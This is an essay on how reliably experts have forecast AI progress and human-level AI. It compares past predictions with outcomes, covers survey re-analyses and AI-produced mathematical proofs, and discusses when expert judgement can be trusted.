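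Shifting a forecast's median requires evidence about the direction of past errors, and anyone who has that evidence should also use the spread of those errors. Suppose that, in comparable forecasts, the ratio of actual to predicted time had a median of 2, and the middle 80% of ratios lay between 0.5 and 8. A forecast of ten years would then become a median of 20 years, with an 80% interval from 5 to 80 years and a 10% chance of arrival within five years. Doubling every date on the expert's own probability curve gives the same median but only a 3% chance within five years, because it leaves out the past cases in which the event came sooner than predicted.

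### Estimates that already include the delay

Multiplying an estimate corrects for delays that the expert forgot, but many experts have already considered delays. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its median is 20 to 30 years away, with a long tail. It already accounts for all potential delays, including substantial regulation, and for the chance that its model is wrong. Tripling the median to between 60 and 90 years would count those delays again.

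Karpathy's ten-year estimate probably contains a correction too, because he based it partly on how earlier predictions had turned out. It is already five to ten times the San Francisco figure, so a listener who triples it is multiplying that figure by 15 to 30. Corrections also compound when a cautious expert pads her estimate, a journalist rounds it up and a reader doubles the journalist's number. None of them can tell from the number alone how the others have adjusted it.

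Some forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts, deliberately leave out certain delays. Anyone who expects such delays should adjust the dates, but multiplying is a poor fit because the size of the adjustment then depends on the length of the forecast. A two-year pause would add about two years to a forecast of either five or forty years, while doubling would add five years to the first and forty to the second. Someone who knows which delay is missing can estimate its length and probability directly. For example, a 50% chance of a two-year pause adds one year to the average wait.

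## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Doubling or tripling an expert's estimate makes sense only if such estimates have usually been too short. The simplest check is to divide the time an event took by the time forecast for it, which gives the realised ratio. If the ratio is 2, doubling the forecast would have given the right date. The table covers forecasts where the event has happened or the stated time has run out.

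| Who | When | What | Time stated | Time taken | Realised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years | 67 years so far | above 3.3 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | 66 years so far | above 3.3 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | a generation (about 25 years) | 59 years so far | above 2.3 |
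| John McCarthy | 1968 | A program beats the chess master David Levy | 10 years | 21 years | 2.1 |
| Elon Musk | 2015 | Teslas have complete autonomy | 2 years | more than 9.5 years | above 4.7 |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | more than 6 months | above 1 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI writes a school history essay | 7 years | 7 years | 1 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI writes simple sorting programs in Python | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
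| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2021 | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy | about 4 years | just over 1 year | about 0.3 |
| Benjamin Todd | 2025 | AI scores 32% on the FrontierMath test | 16 months | 4 months or less | 0.25 or less |
| Bill Gates | 2022 | AI passes a school biology exam | 2 to 3 years | a few months | about 0.1 |
| AI researchers | 2024 | AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics | about 29 years | under 2 years, if the proof stands | about 0.06 |
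| AI researchers | 2022 | Five tasks that ChatGPT could do | 4 to 10 years | 3 months | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The average of the last column would mean very little, because these forecasts are not a random sample. People remember the boldest predictions, and graders prefer questions with a clear answer. The ratios still vary widely, with the highest more than a hundred times the lowest.

### Why settled forecasts mislead

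In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. After 66 years they still can't, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 66/20, or 3.3, and this minimum rises by 0.05 every year. The final ratio will be 3.5 if machines can do all human work in 2030, and 5 if they take until 2060.

Every forecast of human-level AI that has been settled so far was too early, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2035, the researchers who predicted 2061 in the 2016 survey will have waited 19 years instead of 45, or 0.42 times as long as they predicted.

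Forecasts of narrower events, some of which have already happened, can be biased in the other direction. The 2016 survey also asked researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Alexander checked them in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that AI had reached eleven. The median ratio is just above 1 for those eleven and five others that were overdue, among them beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Counting only the eleven gives a median of 0.6, which makes the researchers look much too cautious. Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than forecast and six that came later, and judged the researchers about right, although by the dates he lists, eight were behind schedule.

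The remaining 16 milestones had neither happened nor passed their forecast dates, but each still gives a lower bound. For example, a milestone forecast to take ten years that hasn't happened after seven has a ratio of at least 0.7. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers usually use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps each unfinished case in the calculation up to its lower bound. For all 32 milestones, it gives a median ratio of about 1.2, twice the figure for the finished ones alone. The method assumes that the unfinished milestones are like the rest, which is doubtful because several of them need a robot.

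### The early optimists

Simon, who helped write the Logic Theorist, made his chess forecast in a 1957 talk, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later. In 1968, McCarthy bet Levy that a program would beat him at chess within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, then lost to the program Deep Thought in 1989.

Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date this claim to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them, as long as the machines were more useful elsewhere. Simon's claim was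 about what machines would be able to do, and taken literally it was wrong.

Minsky probably never made his most famous forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, which would give a ratio of at least 7. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found many reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime. That hadn't happened when he died in 2016, but the forecast is hard to grade because he only said it might.

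In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so his forecast isn't due until 2038. He also expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010. By his estimate of that power, about ten trillion calculations a second, one did so around 2000, but it didn't have human-level intelligence.

Those who present Simon and Minsky as the voice of their generation leave out the many computer scientists who expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser puts the peak of excitement between 1956 and 1973 and concludes that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought a couple of decades might be enough. In Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists expected adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group's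 forecasts expired in 1992 and the second's in 2022. The third group, the largest, has not been wrong so far.

Later forecasts are no more representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in one widely used collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI arriving within the next few decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The famous failures therefore come from a small group over roughly fifteen years, whose members shared many assumptions. This makes them much weaker evidence for a general rule of doubling or tripling forecasts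 than they would be if they were independent.

Forecasts of self-driving cars have failed more recently. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that his cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car to supervise it. The ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one depends heavily on what counts as success. If Waymo's first driverless rides around Phoenix in 2020 count, the wait was about five years and the ratio is 2.4.

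### Company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario

The heads of AI companies tend to make shorter-term forecasts. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses AI models to help grade well-known predictions, lists this one as missed. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic. If so, the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 1.2 at Anthropic and higher for the world's code as a whole.

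The website also lists Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 as missed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, calls it "mostly false", because AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. Some of the website's other verdicts are debatable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them. The website marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his career advice but doesn't show whether the software reads scans better than radiologists do.

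Only one of the website's five settled forecasts came true. It was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and he had given that a probability of at least 16%, which falls short of predicting that it would happen. The website deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general.

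In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that leaders were a little too optimistic, and that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is a multiplier of one to three, where one means no correction. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than what happened, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less.

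Todd offers this as a rule of thumb. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he graded his own forecasts, including informal ones where he had to decide what counted as "on track". Most of his measures are test scores, revenue and results in mathematics. They all cover the same burst of progress, so a single surprise could have made many forecasts wrong in the same direction. A rule that works for six-month promises is also of little use for ten-year forecasts, because a delay of a few months matters far less over a decade.

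Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at around 6%.

The forecast graded in most detail is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own development in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts real progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, progress forecast to take 12 months takes about 18 and a half, so the realised ratio is about 1.5 (1/0.65).

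| Grading | Pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, by category of prediction | 58–66% | 1.5–1.7 |
| Early 2026, mean of 15 single predictions | 75% | 1.3 |
| Early 2026, median of 15 single predictions | 84% | 1.2 |
| Later in 2026 | 70–90% | 1.1–1.4 |

The team preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. The later figure comes from a re-evaluation in which the AI Futures Project found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Inverting an average pace also slightly understates the average ratio. If one prediction runs at half pace and another at full pace, the mean pace of 75% gives a ratio of 1.33, but the mean of the two ratios, 2 and 1, is 1.5.

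The accuracy of the scenario's individual predictions varied widely. It had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which was three times as long as predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace in a graph the team had published, which implies that progress took 1.5 times as long as predicted. But the graph contained an error, and growth was at 104% of the pace in a corrected central version of the forecast, slightly faster than predicted.

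The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet. It is less clear whose forecast they were grading. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the finished scenario as the authors' single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median. Measured against the median, the ratio would be lower than 1.5.

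### Forecasts that were too late

When AI Impacts repeated its questions in the summer of 2022, the researchers' forecasts were far less accurate than in 2016. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than they forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had already reached some milestones before the survey. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers forecast that milestone for 2027. They might have misread questions about things that already existed, but misreading is less likely to explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which ChatGPT reached when it came out about three months after the survey. The researchers had placed those four to ten years away.

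Alexander attributes this to people choosing a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Answers like these can look very accurate in one year and very inaccurate in another. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later, or half a year per year. The usual correction for a forecast that slips at that rate is to double the remaining time, but doing so in 2022 would have moved all nine of those dates in the wrong direction.

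The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022 they still expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone soonest. Multiplying every estimate by the same number can't correct this kind of mistake, because it leaves the order unchanged.

Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post predicting the next five years was more accurate. Most of the timing errors that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out were events he expected too late. He expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

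In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI tests, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

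The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underrate new technology in general. The median specialist expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The institute's later panel, LEAP, also underestimated AI progress. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Most panelists expected less. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses problems from programming contests, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of each group on the panel. The score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

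Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread percentages. With steady proportional growth, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, but it is easy to expect 10% to be followed by 12%.

Other forecasters did well on some of the same tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who predicted around the start of 2025 how far AI would advance by the end of that year.

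| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were unusually bullish, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but they still predicted only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the question, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew nearly fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone expected. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about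 0.6% did.

### The unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest miss was on a question in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

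OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an AI-generated proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody outside the company had verified the proof in the week of the announcement. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but could learn very little from its 166 pages.

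A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says this is unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists OpenAI had chosen said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they didn't claim to understand the whole proof. The second half of the problem remains open.

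On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He also published a separate proof about fluids with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that the statement in the code is the real Riemann hypothesis, which the proof-checking software, Lean, can't check by itself. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Nobody outside the team has checked the fluids proof, and a numerical certificate it depends on is still unpublished.

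The Clay Institute can't yet have accepted any of these results, because it requires a solution to be published and then to stand for at least two years. But this wait doesn't change when a problem was solved. If OpenAI's September proof is right, AI solved the problem about 21 months after the survey, and the ratio is 0.06 even if the institute doesn't accept the proof until 2030. If only the Riemann proof is right, the ratio is about 0.07, but that proof is a weaker example of AI solving a problem by itself because a person chose the approach.

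The researchers' median of 2054 left a small chance of a much earlier solution. If the yearly chance is constant and the median is 29 years away, the probability of a solution within 21 months is 1 − 0.5^(1.75/29), or about 4%. Todd, who follows AI closely, gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Some people expected it too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025, which was about nine months too early.

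### Whether one multiplier fits

No single multiplier would have corrected these forecasts. Simon's chess forecast needed a multiplier of 4, but someone who applied the same multiplier to the researchers' mathematics forecast in 2024 would have expected a solution in about 2141. Grouping forecasts by who made them helps a little, since in recent years company leaders' forecasts have mostly been too early and superforecasters' too late. But the same person can err in both directions, as Kokotajlo did when his 2021 forecast for Diplomacy was too late and his forecast in *AI 2027* was, on most measures, somewhat too early.

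The kind of task seems to matter at least as much. Several of the 2016 survey's milestones that came sooner than forecast involved writing or answering questions, while folding laundry was overdue by 2023. Self-driving cars also took far longer than their makers promised. If human-level AI includes physical work, as HLMI does, its date may depend mostly on tasks that have taken longer than forecast, even though forecasts about mathematics are decades too late.

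Forecasting test scores well is also a different skill from predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast faster progress on the tests than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about test scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in this way because Erdil thinks test scores are weaker evidence of how close human-level AI is than Lifland does.

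A forecast of human-level AI can be split into the wait until AI masters the tests and the further wait until it can do everything else. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 allowed five years for the first part and fifteen for the second. If AI masters the tests in one year, the first part takes a fifth of the time she allowed, but the total falls only from 20 years to 16. The total falls further only if the early success also shows that the second part is shorter than she thought. It might, since AI that is very good at mathematics and programming could speed up the remaining research, but the tests don't measure that effect directly.

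The history of computer chess is a reason not to assume that the second part will be short. Muehlhauser recounts that some of the first AI researchers believed a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. But Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else. Today's models are far more general, and mathematical research is much closer than chess to the work people are paid for. But a mathematician's job includes explaining a proof so that others can build on it, and Maynard told NPR it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof.

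Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the specialists gave 9%.

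## Whether expertise in AI helps in dating human-level AI

Research on expert judgement gives a reason to doubt that expertise in AI helps in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts develop reliable judgement when they repeatedly face similar problems, soon find out whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. Human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody has had practice at predicting it. If this argument is right, a researcher's confidence in a date is no evidence that the date is accurate.

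### Where expert judgement works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in people's intuitions, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to agree most of the time. They adopted the definition of skilled intuition given by Herbert Simon, who had made the famous forecast about computer chess. Simon thought it was simply recognition, in which a sign in the situation calls up a pattern from the expert's memory. For example, nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how.

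Experts can develop this kind of intuition only in an environment of high validity, where the signs they observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. Sick babies show such signs, but share prices probably don't, because buyers would already have pushed up the price of any share that public information showed would rise. Experts also need a chance to learn the signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

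Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argues that psychologists disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied experts doing different kinds of tasks. Some had mostly studied clinical psychologists, who must predict how people will behave, while others had studied physicists, whose problems do not change. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found skill among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. He placed nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

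The table applies the main conditions to a weather forecast and to a date for human-level AI.

| Condition | What it requires | Rain tomorrow | First human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The expert makes the same kind of judgement many times | Hundreds of forecasts a year | It can arrive for the first time only once |
| Feedback | The expert soon learns whether she was right | Within a day | After years or decades, perhaps with a dispute about definitions |
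| Validity | Observable signs have a stable relationship to the outcome | Pressure, wind and humidity follow known physics | Nobody knows which signs come before it, or by how long |
| Decomposition | The expert can judge parts of the problem separately | Temperature, moisture and the movement of fronts | Partly possible, but nobody has a complete list of parts |

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. When forecasts are reliable, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance on each of 100 days, it will usually rain on between 61 and 79 of them. If it rains on only 50, she knows she has been overestimating. An AI researcher who gives a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2040 will get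 only one result, and neither outcome would show that 70% was wrong.

Weather forecasters owe much of this success to the task. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that the accuracy of temperature and rain forecasts differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. Forecasters are also worse at predicting hail than ordinary rain. A person who excels at a predictable task would probably lose most of that advantage if asked to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

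When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained even after he learned this. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. A researcher who hears the same argument for an early date from ten colleagues may therefore become much more confident without learning much.

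The argument's conclusion is a little too strong. Kahneman and Klein say that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is not consistently high, so confidence may still be weak evidence. They were also writing about intuitive judgements. Karpathy's estimate of ten years is clearly an intuitive judgement, but a date calculated from a model depends on the model's assumptions. Experts can also do better by splitting the problem into parts and testing themselves on predictions that can be checked sooner.

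### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala compared this theory with actual predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single date. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year by which the predictor gave a 50% chance if one was stated, and the median answer if the prediction came from a group. When someone had predicted superintelligence or something slightly below human level, he kept the date unchanged. Some statements required guesswork, since "within thirty years" could be a range with a midpoint of fifteen years or a deadline of thirty.

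The resulting dates were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. If predictions are spread evenly over a century, at most a fifth can be within ten years of the true date, so most of the predictors must be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well.

They also found that 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which they considered weak evidence that people prefer that range. A cynic would say that twenty years is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important and too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during her career. Twenty could also be a convenient round number.

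Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their waiting times were much like those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. But the failed group could contain only predictions with fairly short waits, because a 1970 prediction of "a hundred years" can't fail until 2070. The resemblance suggests that people keep choosing similar numbers, but it doesn't show that the latest prediction of "twenty years" is wrong.

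Their most striking result was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). They concluded that there was no sign that expertise helped.

### What survived the re-analysis

That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't identify the experts. A column labelled "expert authority" marked exactly 62 predictions, but it recorded how people had reached them. It appears to have combined experts who relied on their own intuition with non-experts who relied on experts. The other 33 predictions included some by experts who had given reasons. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

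Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. "AGI researchers" work directly on general intelligence, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Experts and non-experts predict different dates, but we can't infer from this who is more accurate. AGI researchers' answers are closer to futurists' than to other AI researchers', possibly because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. If so, their early dates come partly from the views they held before entering the field rather than entirely from what they learned in it.

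AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough cleaning of the collection, which removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions made by the same person within ten years. These and other changes reduced the 95 predictions to 65. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap between these two groups was about five years among their most optimistic members and at least sixty among the least optimistic.

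The predictions are still widely scattered after the correction, because the scatter didn't depend on the misread column. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still tended to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years, though the data were very sparse. AI Impacts also found that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000. If they had all been predicting the same date, the wait should have shortened by a year each year, but its correlation with the year of the prediction was slightly positive, at 0.13. This is a weak test, because most of the predictions were made within about twenty years. The six made before 1980 were noticeably more optimistic than the rest.

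Grace didn't have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the original comparison. The remaining evidence suggests that predictors disagree too much for most of them to be right, but not that a non-expert would have done just as well.

### Whether people place AI within their own lifetimes

Critics sometimes say that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after.

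AI Impacts tested the idea another way, using the cleaned data. If people predicted that human-level AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, someone aged 30 who expected to live to 80 would predict a wait of about fifty years, and someone aged 60 would predict about twenty. The predicted wait should then fall steeply with age, but the correlation between the two was practically zero (−0.017). In such a small collection, a few very distant dates could hide a weak tendency, but probably not a strong one.

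The looser claim that people expect to live to see AI is harder to test, because a 35-year-old who predicts it in twenty years expects to see it, whatever her reasons for choosing that number.

### Pressures on what people say in public

The date an expert gives publicly for human-level AI may differ from the one they privately believe. The head of an AI company may find it easier to raise money, recruit researchers and support the share price if people think human-level AI is close. A professor who remembers the field's past embarrassments may prefer to give a late date, or none. Both motives are plausible, but claims that a speaker has one are usually conjecture based on the speaker's job.

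A wish to promote their companies may not explain why some people in AI give early dates. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, sees the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the start of a significant change and thinks 2027 could change humanity's future. Meta would benefit if investors believed him, but the proof came from a mathematician at Anthropic, a competitor, and its model Claude, which suggests he wasn't just advertising Meta. Others give early dates after leaving the industry's big companies. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He was warning about the danger, so he probably wasn't trying to promote his former employer.

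Muehlhauser found that experts went quiet about human-level AI after the early failures, which is slight evidence that they feared embarrassment. But people who avoid the subject don't necessarily think human-level AI is far away.

The best evidence is about bias from who chooses to make public predictions. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later. For AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in a set of interviews. For AGI researchers, it was 2033 in public statements and 2040 in a survey of participants at a 2009 AGI conference. Only about half of the surveys gave later dates than the matching statements, and the groups were small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

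A difference like this can arise even if everyone is honest. Suppose half of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and half expect it later. If half of the first group announce a date but only a tenth of the second group do, the public will hear 25 early dates and 5 late ones. More than 80% of the published predictions will be early, though only half of the researchers expect an early date. A 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that Armstrong and Sotala's collection probably had this problem.

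Journalists then choose among the published dates, and a striking year can replace a more careful forecast, as happened in reporting on the *AI 2027* scenario. After its authors published a new model in December 2025, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years. But the article also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo describing a smaller change. He wrote that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* says that several news articles made "substantial errors" about the forecasters' views. This is one case, described by the people who felt misrepresented, so it doesn't show how often interviews and news reports distort dates.

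### What experts may still know

AI researchers are experts in at least some of what they do. Kahneman and Klein call skill that covers only part of a profession's work "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, are good at checking unpaid bills but worse at spotting fraud. Many AI experiments give results within days or weeks, so the people who run them can learn to judge which methods will work and which obstacles are serious. An outsider may not know that language models have trouble learning on the job, let alone which solutions researchers have already tried.

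But recognising an obstacle is easier than knowing how long it will last. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which mostly takes time and money, and "insight", which takes new ideas. Managers can often estimate grind fairly well, at least when other people are doing the work, but insight is much harder to predict. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that they thought a solution probably wasn't close. Alpöge and Claude announced a proof 14 years later.

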